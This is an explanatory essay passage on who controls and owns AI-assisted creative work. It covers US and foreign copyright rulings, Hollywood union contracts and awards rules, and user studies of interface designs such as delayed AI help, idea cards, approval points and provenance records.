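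In the US Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt hundreds of times does not make the user the author of the resulting picture. The Office calls this "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the program makes them. It does not count choosing the best picture as authorship either. The law professor Daniel Gervais told the Office that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, is not the author of that picture.

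The dice comparison is unfair to someone who revises prompts carefully. A user who sees a standing cat and adds "seated in an armchair" has ruled out standing cats, whereas a second throw of the dice doesn't depend on the first. Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, argued that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. The Office accepts that better technology could change its conclusion, but it also thinks progress could reduce users' control, since some systems rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it.

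The Office does not require artists to foresee the result, though Chiang's argument about interfaces would. Jackson Pollock could not predict exactly where the paint would land, but he chose the colours, the layers and the placement, and carried out these choices with his own movements.

### What a person can own

People own the copyright in what they made themselves, as long as it is still perceptible in the AI output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses, gave the drawing to an image generator and asked for a photorealistic version. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in it, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. It refused to register *Suryast*, a photograph that a program had repainted in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, because the photograph was no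 longer clearly visible and the applicant had too little control over the repainting.

People can also copyright the way they select and arrange AI material, or their changes to it, if these are creative enough. In a comic book with Midjourney images, the Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the images. Arranging only two or three elements is usually not enough. Brainstorming with AI does not affect copyright, provided the author refers to the output without putting it into the work.

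Applied to the ferry story, these principles would probably give the following results:

| What the writer does | What US copyright would cover |
|---|---|
| Types the premise and accepts the story | Nothing in the story |
| Revises the prompt 200 times and picks the best version | Nothing in the story |
| Has the AI turn her own first-person draft into the third person | Her wording, as far as it survives |
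| Cuts up several AI versions, reorders them and rewrites parts | Her arrangement and her changes |
| Asks the AI for comments or a twist, then writes every sentence | All her prose |

A writer who uses AI as a soundboard keeps her full copyright. Under the co-worker model, she holds copyright only in her own contribution and cannot name the AI as joint author. The tool model gives her less protection than its name suggests, because a writer who plans every scene and has the program write them has mostly supplied ideas, which copyright does not protect.

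Copyright law favors almost the opposite of what produced variety in the experiments. Hosanagar and Ahn's most varied AI stories came from students who left the drafting to ChatGPT, and those students would own little of the prose. A writer who takes a chatbot's plot and writes every sentence herself gets the copyright, even though several other writers may have used the same plot.

### Thirty-five edits in ten minutes

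*A Single Piece of American Cheese* shows how little arrangement can be enough for copyright registration. Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, made it to find the least human work the Office would accept. *Cheese and AI* (Patry, 2025) describes the steps. Keirsey's prompt asked for fractured glass, faces in the facets and "spaghetti noodle hair". He generated three images, chose one and placed it on a larger digital canvas. He then used inpainting, in which the user marks a region and the model regenerates only that part. He did this more than 35 times in ten minutes, adding a third eye, melting cheese, an upper body and internal organs.

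Most of this does not count towards copyright under the Office's test. The first prompt conveyed ideas, and picking one image out of three is not a creative act. The AI created each new part in response to a prompt, as Winshel (2025) points out in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*. That left Keirsey's choice of where to change the picture and which version of each part to keep. Invoke (2025) claimed only this selection, coordination and arrangement, and likened the picture to a collage. The Office refused the application in August 2024 but accepted it on 30 January 2025.

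Regional editing lets a user control where individual elements go, which is why, according to the Office, 35 small prompts can succeed where hundreds of large ones fail. Keirsey did have that control, since he could add an eye in one spot and leave the rest of the face alone. But the model still designed the eye, so his protection is narrow. Copying the whole picture might infringe his copyright, but copying only the eye probably would not. Winshel expects the real test to come when the owner of such a work sues someone for copying it.

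### Thaler and Allen

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he said his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The ruling stands, but the Court could still consider the human-author requirement in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court declines to consider whether AI alone can create copyrighted* (2026).

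Thaler's case gives working artists little guidance, because he said he had played no part in making the picture. The courts therefore didn't have to decide how large a part would have been enough for copyright.

Jason Allen used hundreds of prompts in Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an award at a state fair. The US Copyright Office refused to register it in 2023, and Allen sued. In August 2025 he asked a federal court in Colorado to rule on the refusal without a trial and compared using AI to using a camera, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. In January 2026 the Office asked the court to uphold its decision. According to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the Office argues that Allen is claiming creative expression that Midjourney produced. Law360 had listed no ruling by June 2026.

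Allen's best comparison is with the camera, since the photographer in the 1884 case had not drawn anything either. But that photographer had chosen the pose and the draperies, and Allen needs to identify similar choices in his picture. If the court accepts that repeated prompting can involve such choices, many more AI images will qualify for copyright. If it sides with the Copyright Office, people who work mainly by prompting will also need to draw, edit or arrange something to qualify.

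### Countries where more prompting can count

In a 2023 infringement case, the Beijing Internet Court recognized copyright in an image made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which is the result Allen wants. Like American courts, it accepted that an author must be human. But it found that the user's choice of more than 150 prompts, with later adjustments, showed intellectual achievement and personal expression. The ruling does not bind other Chinese courts. A draft AI law by Chinese scholars would base protection on how much the user contributed to the final presentation of the content, which would leave room for the same approach.

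Japan's official guidelines also differ from the American view. They list four factors: the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the selection among outputs, and later human corrections. The U.S. Copyright Office dismisses the number of attempts, comparing further tries to more rolls of the dice.

British law goes further, at least on paper. A 1988 statute grants 50 years of copyright in computer-generated works with no human author to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them. This might cover a story ghostwritten by AI, but when Britain's intellectual property office reviewed the provision in 2022, no court had applied it to AI. The government opened another consultation in December 2024. A picture like Allen's could therefore be protected by copyright in China, might be protected in Britain and, if the US Copyright Office is right, is not protected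 in the United States.

### Hollywood's contracts

Union agreements protect the people doing the work, regardless of who owns it. The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, won AI rules in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Under the agreement, AI-written text does not count as literary material, so a chatbot's draft cannot reduce a writer's credit. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require them to. Companies must also disclose when material they give writers contains AI output. DLA Piper (2023) adds that the Guild can challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI.

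The Guild's members approved a successor agreement in April 2026, which runs until May 2030. It keeps all the 2023 protections, according to the Writers Guild of America East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Under a new clause in the Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026), a company must notify the Guild if an outside firm pays it for the right to train a commercial, public-facing AI system on writers' work. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including payment, "if any". The clause gives the Guild no veto and does not cover a studio that trains its own system.

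Under this contract, a writer can use AI as a tool, a co-worker or a soundboard if she and the company both agree. She does not have to keep a log or a record of her drafts to prove how much of a script is hers. The contract mainly limits the studio, which cannot make her use a chatbot or count one as a previous writer. Studios also have a reason to keep writers involved, because a script written entirely by AI would have no US copyright. Copyright could still protect the human contributions to a film based on that script.

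Actors have a different problem, because AI can copy or replace them without their taking part. The 2023 agreement of their union, SAG-AFTRA, requires producers to get an actor's informed consent to make a digital replica, and to pay for it. Producers also need consent if they prompt a generator with an actor's name and features to create a new performer who recognisably shares a feature, such as the actor's eyes.

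In June 2026, members ratified a four-year successor, the Associated Press reported. It adds limits on synthetic performers, which are generated entirely by AI and do not replicate a particular person. A producer must now show "significant additional value" before using one in place of a live actor or that actor's digital double, according to RedShark News. Union leaders expect this rule and an arbitration clause to limit synthetic performers to a few unusual cases. They may be right, but that depends on what arbitrators accept as "value".

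The actors' contract allows AI to extend a performance if the actor agrees, and requires the producer to justify using an AI co-star. Both unions' agreements put most of the burden on the company that wants to use AI, whereas copyright law puts it on the artist.

### Oscars and Grammys

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences began with a general principle. Under its rules for the 98th Oscars, AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and members would consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship.

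The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) are stricter in two categories. Acting nominations are open only to roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays must be "human-authored". The Academy can also ask film-makers for more information about their use of generative AI and about human authorship.

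Binns and Thomas (2026) emphasise that the Academy's rules do not ban AI from films. Voters judge whether humans drove a film's creative direction. A director can probably use AI as a tool, co-worker or soundboard for visual effects. For a screenplay, using AI as a soundboard looks safe and having it ghostwrite does not. The announcement gives no threshold for the cases in between. Copyright can cover only the parts of a script that the writer wrote, but the Academy has to accept or reject the whole screenplay. It would have to decide, for instance, whether two AI-drafted scenes that the writer has revised disqualify a screenplay with sixty other scenes.

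The Academy would not say whether an upcoming AI-generated performance by Val Kilmer would be eligible under its acting rule, but promised to review it individually, according to Euronews' *Oscars new rules announced AI actors and scripts cannot win awards* (2026). An AI-generated performance seems to fail the requirement that a human performed the role, even if everyone concerned consented to it.

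In 2023, the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, adopted a rule that applies to each category separately. A work with no human authorship is ineligible. In other works, the human contribution must be meaningful, more than minimal and relevant to the award, so a song with AI-generated vocals can compete for its songwriting if people wrote the words or the music. This rule allows AI as a co-worker more clearly than the Oscars' screenplay rule does.

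### Do these rules reward control or record-keeping?

To Patry, the changes to *American Cheese* seemed slight, and he thinks the Office changed its mind because Invoke could show the choices behind them. Invoke's software stored each accepted edit as a separate layer, and the Office watched a video of the whole process. Few artists will have such tools or lawyers like Invoke's. A painter who spends a month reworking an AI background by hand and throws away the early versions might have more trouble proving authorship than Keirsey did after ten minutes of work. Artists might also start making edits just to have them on record.

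One reply is that a record is only evidence, so its value depends on what it shows. A complete log of Allen's prompts would not satisfy the Copyright Office, because it would show only prompts. A log can also hurt the person who keeps it by showing that she accepted the first draft unchanged. But when a finished picture doesn't show who made which part, people need another way to find out.

This is a good defence of the legal test but a weaker one of how it works in practice. The test demands so little creativity that many applicants who have edited and arranged AI output will pass if they can document what they did, so the outcome may depend on their documents. Winshel notes that the Office could have asked how much the final image differed from the first AI output. *American Cheese* would have done poorly by that measure. But a stricter test would be hard to justify, since the law has never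 demanded much creativity from people who work without AI and can protect a casual snapshot as well as a carefully staged portrait.

For writing, records are even weaker evidence. A novelist who reads a chatbot's scene on her phone and types it into her manuscript leaves much the same log as one who made it up. The Office asks applicants to disclose AI material that is more than minimal, but it will often have to take their word. The writers' contract partly avoids this problem, because a studio knows whether the draft it hands to a writer came from a chatbot. But this works only when whoever must disclose the AI material also supplied it.

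## Which design choices shift control between person and machine?

Software designers divide much of the control between artist and program before work begins, whereas copyright examiners look at control after the work is finished. Designers decide whether a program waits for the artist or acts first, how much it produces at a time and which parts of the result the artist can change. Most people do not get instructions like those Hosanagar and Ahn gave their students, so they probably work in whatever way the software makes easiest.

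### When help arrives

A program that offers ideas immediately invites ghostwriting or co-working. If it waits until the person has some ideas, it can respond to them, as a soundboard does. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by asking 60 people for at least three arguments supporting a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others could open it only after saving three ideas of their own.

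| Measure | AI from the start | AI after three own ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per person | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Overlap with the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Credit to oneself (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Credit to the AI (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.2 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in the number of ideas (P = 0.063). The overlap result is weaker evidence that waiting protects originality than it looks. Part of the difference comes from the study design, because the second group had to write three ideas before seeing any of the AI's. The overlap score also rises with the number of AI suggestions a person asked for, and the first group may have asked for more.

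The effect on how people felt is clearer. People who started with the AI lost some confidence in their creativity during the task, while the others did not. One of them wrote that the AI's speed "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process". The group that had to wait spent about two minutes longer on the task, so its stronger sense of ownership may come partly from doing more work. Nobody rated the arguments, so it is unclear whether waiting improved them. But the change is easy to make, since it only requires locking a button.

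### Pictures that look finished too soon

Designers call anchoring on an example "design fixation". In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image generator helps people escape it. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, caring chatbot. Everyone saw the same example avatar, which had 14 distinctive features. One group worked without help, another could use Google's image search, and the third could use Midjourney.

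Two raters counted how many of the 14 features reappeared in each sketch. The researchers' statistical model implies a little over three for people working without help and nearly five for people using Midjourney. Almost as many reappeared for people using image search, which also reduced the number of sketches more than Midjourney did. The problem may therefore be looking at other finished pictures, and the time this takes away from drawing, more than anything specific to AI.

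Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues traced the fixation partly to the prompts people wrote and partly to how they used the resulting images. Some people also became fixated on the AI's images instead of the example. The count of 14 features does not measure this, because a sketch that closely copies a Midjourney image may have nothing in common with the example.

One remedy is to show the user ideas before generating a full picture. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) introduces HAICo, a system that does this. For a poster telling students to spend less time on their phones, HAICo first shows a grid of cards, each with a title, a short description and a thumbnail. The ideas come from distant fields such as mythology and internet memes. The user can edit a card, write a new one or ask for more, and HAICo generates a full picture only from a card the user has chosen.

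Twenty-four people, none with formal art training, spent one session making posters with HAICo and another with ChatGPT, and downloaded the posters they thought were ready to print. They explored an average of 2.9 different ideas with HAICo and 2.0 with ChatGPT, and raters scored the HAICo posters higher for novelty (3.2 out of 5, against 2.4). Usefulness scores did not differ significantly. The two systems differed in many ways, so the experiment cannot show how much the idea cards contributed. Four of the five raters had also been participants, though they did not know which system had produced each poster.

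More novel posters did not always mean more control. Two participants felt that HAICo had reduced them to choosing among its ideas, two others felt more in control than with ChatGPT, and two felt equally little ownership with both tools. Idea cards delay the picture, but the AI still offers the first ideas, which favours the co-worker model, whereas Qin's locked button makes the person go first.

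### A sentence or a paragraph

The length of a suggestion also affects how much of the writing the person does. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024), 131 people each wrote three argumentative essays of at least 250 words: one alone, one with suggestions for the next sentence and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. GPT-3 generated five suggestions at a time, only when the writer pressed Tab, and the writer could edit or dismiss any of them.

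Paragraph suggestions raised essay quality by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, while sentence suggestions lowered it by 0.29. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that single sentences interrupt writers by making them keep switching between writing and judging, whereas a paragraph gives them a structure to adapt. People who seldom write gained the most from paragraph suggestions, 0.53 points. Professional writers showed no reliable gain, but the study included only about seven of them.

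Writers' sense of ownership fell by 3.7 points on a 20-point scale when the AI suggested sentences and by 5.7 when it suggested paragraphs. Their satisfaction fell by about two points in both cases, even though the paragraph suggestions improved their essays.

The length of the suggestions helps to explain the larger loss. The software limited a sentence suggestion to about 22 words and a paragraph to about 110, so a writer who accepted everything could reach 250 words with about a dozen sentences or three paragraphs. In both cases she asks for every suggestion and can reject it, so she keeps the initiative and the final say. But choosing from a list of five only three times gives her little control over the essay, and co-writing has nearly become ghostwriting. A newer model might improve the essays at either length, but it would not give the writer more choices.

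### Prompts, sketches, menus and style settings

A prompt changes the whole picture. A person who can mark a region, edit a layer or draw a line can fix one thing and leave the rest alone, which favours the tool model. Keirsey had this kind of control when he regenerated his picture region by region. *Inkspire* (2025) lets designers steer an image generator with repeated sketches, to counter design fixation. A designer can use a rough sketch to show where a chair's legs go without describing the chair in words.

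HAICo turns a refinement request, such as making the students at the back of a poster do something more fun, into a menu of named settings, each with options the user can pick or rewrite. In one poster, a cow's role could be "a friendly mascot", "a playful coach" or "a tour guide". Participants needed about half as many refinement requests per idea as with ChatGPT, and they changed at least one of the preset options in three-quarters of refinements.

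Menus show people what they can change, but in this study the AI wrote the options. One participant asked for Mexican-style art, saw "Aztec" among the options and chose it. The menu showed this person more choices than a prompt would have, but the AI had suggested "Aztec". Four people complained that the new picture did not reflect the options they had picked, and three wanted to alter the image directly.

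*GhostWriter* (Yeh, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example for writing, an editor tested with 18 people. By default, the editor analyses the text after every 100 new characters and summarises the writer's style in plain words, covering tone, voice, word choice and the structure of sentences and paragraphs. The writer can correct this description, mark passages she likes or dislikes, and lock the style so that it stops changing. The novelist writing about the ferry could replace "formal" with "dry, slightly superstitious" and get the next passage in that voice.

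An editable description of the AI's style gives a writer real control over its wording in general, but very little over any particular sentence. Yeh and colleagues found that such settings gave people several ways to steer the AI's style, though the study had no comparison group. Zhang and colleagues found that suggestions in people's own style restored some sense of ownership, but also led them to take more of their text from the AI.

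Controls also don't help people who don't understand them. Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, watched eight artists and hobbyists try an image generator called Leonardo AI. Its "creativity strength" setting determines how far the result strays from the user's own picture, but one participant said an explanation of it would have been very helpful. Another ignored the unfamiliar terms and typed "in the box that looks like it's for typing".

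Adding explanations is an obvious way to give people more control, but many people dislike them. In a survey of 159 artists and hobbyists, the most popular way of learning was through third-party online tutorials, closely followed by experimenting on one's own. Liu and colleagues then gave 17 people a simple visual guide to how the AI works. Some who found it helpful still preferred to experiment, because they felt guidance could limit their creativity. The best compromise is probably help that people can open when they want it.

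### Correcting the AI's guesses before it generates

People usually discover what a program has assumed from a short prompt only when they see the finished picture. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind prototype, the Proactive Co-Creator, that shows these assumptions first. If someone asks for a cat hosting a party, the system draws a diagram with solid borders around the details in the prompt and dashed borders around those the AI assumed, such as a patio. The person can edit any of them before the system makes an image, story or video.

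The Proactive Co-Creator also asks questions, each with three to five possible answers and a "You Decide" button that leaves the choice to the AI. Another setting determines how much the AI may add. At the lowest level it keeps to what the prompt contains, at the middle level it might add a party table, and at the highest it might add a disco ball. A person can choose what to hand over one decision at a time, much like the Chinese painters who kept the face and handed over the background.

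Wang and Pushkarna asked eight colleagues, five of them in AI research or engineering, to use it for half an hour. On a scale where 3 meant no change, their ratings averaged 4.1 for sense of agency, 3.9 for control, 3.2 for ownership and 2.8 for authorship. All eight said the questions gave them more agency than their usual tools did. They were judging those tools from memory, and the study tested no other system, so the ratings are only weak evidence.

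In the comments, one designer said the AI's questions had exposed things they had not thought through. Another participant, who had chosen between options at every step, felt no ownership and was no longer sure the result was what they had originally wanted. A third thought they might have felt more ownership if they had arrived with their own idea. Correcting the AI's guesses makes it a better tool for someone who knows what they want, but the same questions can lead someone who is still exploring to a picture they never really chose.

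### When one request sets off many steps

Suppose the writer asks an AI agent for an animated film of the ferry story. The agent might write a script, design the pilot, draw a storyboard, generate the shots and add the voices. If it makes the pilot 30 when she had imagined a man near retirement, every later step will repeat the mistake. The agent has to redo only the design if she objects as soon as she sees it, but four steps if she sees only the finished film.

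At an approval point, the program stops and waits for the person, so a good one comes just before steps that take a lot of work to repeat. In the Proactive Co-Creator, Wang and Pushkarna put it immediately before generation. The system combines the person's answers and edits into a rewritten prompt, marks what has changed and lets the person check it. The person can also skip this check. In Yeh's editor, the approval point comes after generation, when the writer inserts each passage, deletes it or asks for another.

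Between approval points, an agent makes many small decisions. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a system built to find out who makes such decisions. It uses language models to break a conversation into requirements, the smallest conditions that somebody could check, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. It then traces each requirement to the person or AI that introduced it, and to any earlier remark that prompted it.

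One study applied CoTrace to 638 conversations that people had shared from five chatbot services, nearly half of them about writing. People contributed between 75 and 89 per cent of the goal-setting, depending on the kind of task. The AI contributed more as the goals became more specific, often deciding details but rarely deciding what people were making.

Vague requests leave many more of these details to the assistant. In simulations where language models played both the user and the assistant, the assistant introduced 31 per cent of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70 per cent when the simulated user gave only vague directions. In one case, the simulated user suggested only that two mathematical problems might be relevant to a literature review, and the assistant decided, among other things, that the section must be a single flowing narrative without subheadings.

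For academic writing, AI introduced 33 per cent of the requirements in ordinary chats but only 5 per cent in conversations with agents. The lower figure may understate the agents' influence, because CoTrace looks for explicit requirements, and an agent that silently makes the pilot 30 may never state one. In the simulations, agents sent most of their messages after they had acted, usually to report what they had done.

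When Kim and colleagues made the simulated agent send a message before each action, its share of the requirements rose from 25 to 43 per cent. By their measure, this gives the AI more influence over the goals. I expect people would prefer the messages anyway, because they could object to a plan before the agent acts on it.

 The extra messages did not clearly improve the results, since the number of requirements had almost no relation to the quality of the output.

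People also misjudge how much they have decided. Ten people planned a trip with a chatbot and then read CoTrace's analysis of the conversation. Nine noticed something they had missed, and on average they lowered their rating of their own share in carrying out the task by 1.8 points on a five-point scale, though the scores on the screen may have swayed them. One agreed with the final plan but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". An approval point could address that problem. A "Continue" button would not help much, but a list of what the agent decided without instructions, like the dashed borders around the patio, would show the writer that her pilot is 30.

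Too many such lists would create the "meaningless approvals" that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns about. One of Wang and Pushkarna's designers found that the system's notifications interrupted creative thinking.

### Undo and veto

A veto lets a person stop a change before it enters the work, while undo lets them remove it afterwards if they notice it. Both shift control toward the person, and Singh and colleagues' scale of control depends largely on these two features.

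Undo works badly when the program changes several things at once. Four of the 24 people in Wen's study complained that ChatGPT altered parts of a picture they wanted to keep. Reverting to the previous version would restore those parts but also remove the change they had asked for. One participant resorted to prompts such as "do not change the previous elements, only add". Layers and regions avoid this problem because the person can undo one edit and keep the others.

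People also need to be able to return to ideas they have abandoned. Nine participants found earlier ideas hard to track or revisit in ChatGPT's single conversation, whereas HAICo keeps each direction in its own tab. Most of them explored another idea while waiting for an image to generate.

A veto on its own doesn't make people feel that a work is theirs. Dhillon's writers could dismiss every suggestion and change every word, yet they still felt less ownership. None of these studies isolated the effect of undo or veto, so how much each contributes is unknown.

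### Adding effort on purpose

Software companies usually try to make their products effortless, but some researchers deliberately add friction, meaning effort or interruption that makes people stop and think. *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (2026) argues that people develop creative judgement through this friction. It quotes research on teaching creative coding that warns that very fast tools may leave students with "directorial agency rather than learned craft".

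Qin's locked button, one kind of friction, makes people both write three ideas and wait, so its effect could come from either. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) sets out an experiment that separates the two. One version of a writing program makes the AI available once the writer has engaged with the task, and the other makes it available after a matched amount of time. If both versions worked equally well, a simple timer would be enough.

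*Beyond Compliance* (2026) suggests that an AI could help creative writers by refusing some of their requests. If a program declined to write the end of a story, the writer would go back to her own notes or ask a friend. This favours the soundboard model, unless she switches to a program that will write the ending for her.

Some designers in *Drag or Traction* (2026) found friction useful, while others rejected the same friction. When the AI was slow, one designer left it running in the background and worked on something else. Friction is meant to discourage people from copying the AI's output word for word, but one participant who had done so when nothing stood in the way rejected it outright. The paper suggests sharing the effort between the person and the AI, for instance by pairing a cryptic suggestion with an "explain" switch.

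These reactions make friction hard to design. If people can turn it off, those who rely most on the AI will probably do so, and if they can't, they may stop using the tool. Friction seems best suited to classrooms, where a teacher can require it, and to artists who choose it for themselves.

### Names and personas

A name gives the user no new powers, but it can change where she expects to have control and who gets the credit.

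A persona has more effect when it changes what the person has to do. One speaker at the workshop that Singla and colleagues describe proposed casting the AI as a naive mentee. A designer who has to explain to a beginner why the logo is too small may discover that she has no good reason for thinking so. This is close to the soundboard model, except that the person gives much of the feedback.

A friendly name probably won't restore ownership by itself, since Zhang and colleagues' participants felt a similar loss with "Emma" as with unnamed suggestions.

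### Records the writer can see

A provenance record, which the previous section treated as evidence for a copyright office, can also affect how someone works. For *The Hallmark Effect*, Hoque, Mashiat and colleagues (2024) built HaLLMark, an editor that colours AI-written text orange and AI-influenced text green. A timeline shows each prompt with its related passage, and a panel gives the percentage of text the user wrote.

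Thirteen creative writers used HaLLMark to write short stories. Hoque and colleagues report that it encouraged them to evaluate the AI's help from the start and gave them a sense of control and ownership. The study did not compare HaLLMark with an ordinary editor, but the tool could plausibly have these effects, since a writer who asked only for comments would notice if half the page were highlighted in orange as AI-written.

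Percentages can mislead, however. The Authors Guild told writers to limit AI-generated text to 5 per cent but, according to Hoque and colleagues, did not explain how to measure it. A writer who takes the AI's twist but writes every sentence herself has used no AI text. The green marking is meant to catch such cases, as is CoTrace, which follows ideas through the conversation.

Even with a detailed record, people can disagree about how much help is too much. Kim and colleagues had two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, review the same students' conversations with an AI. The two reviewers saw broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student's work 0 and the other left the score at 100.

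### Turning a ghostwriter into a soundboard

Imagine a simple ghostwriting program. It has a box for a request and a button marked "Generate", and it puts a complete story into the writer's document. She can accept the story or try again. Three changes turn it into a soundboard:

| Setting | Ghostwriter | Soundboard |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI responds | As soon as the writer types a request | After she has saved a scene of her own |
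| What it produces | A complete story | Up to three questions or remarks about passages in her scene, with no replacement wording |
| Where the output goes | Into the document | Into the margin, with no button to insert it |

The writer types that a ferry pilot finds his own name on a list of drowned passengers. The AI doesn't respond, so she writes the opening scene and saves it. The AI then asks who typed the list and points out that the pilot reads it twice and reacts the same way both times. She decides that his daughter typed it, cuts the second reading and writes the next scene.

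Each of these changes would fail without the others. If the writer has to write first but the AI still produces a complete story, it will rewrite her scene, and most people in Maier and colleagues' experiment accepted such rewriting without developing it further. If the AI offers only remarks but responds to a bare premise, it has almost nothing to comment on, and its remarks will tend to become plot ideas. If the AI's story is moved into the margin and nothing else changes, she can still copy it into her draft.

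Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis propose something similar for language models in general in *Assistance, Not Usurpation*. They want the AI to refine work instead of producing finished products, to ask about unclear requests before starting, and to leave the final judgement to the person. But they also want it to generate alternatives for people to choose from, which makes their design more of a co-worker than this one.

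With the soundboard, people who seldom write would lose the paragraph suggestions that improved their essays in Dhillon's study. Someone with no idea at all would get no help, whereas 13 of Wen's 24 participants said the idea cards had helped them get started. The program could ask such a person questions before the first scene, such as what the pilot is afraid of, without suggesting answers.

Writers can also easily get around the lock by saving a page of nonsense or opening a chatbot in another window, as some Textfocals users did. The settings won't stop someone who wants the AI to write the story, but they may help a writer who wants comments and would otherwise have accepted a finished story because it was already on the screen.
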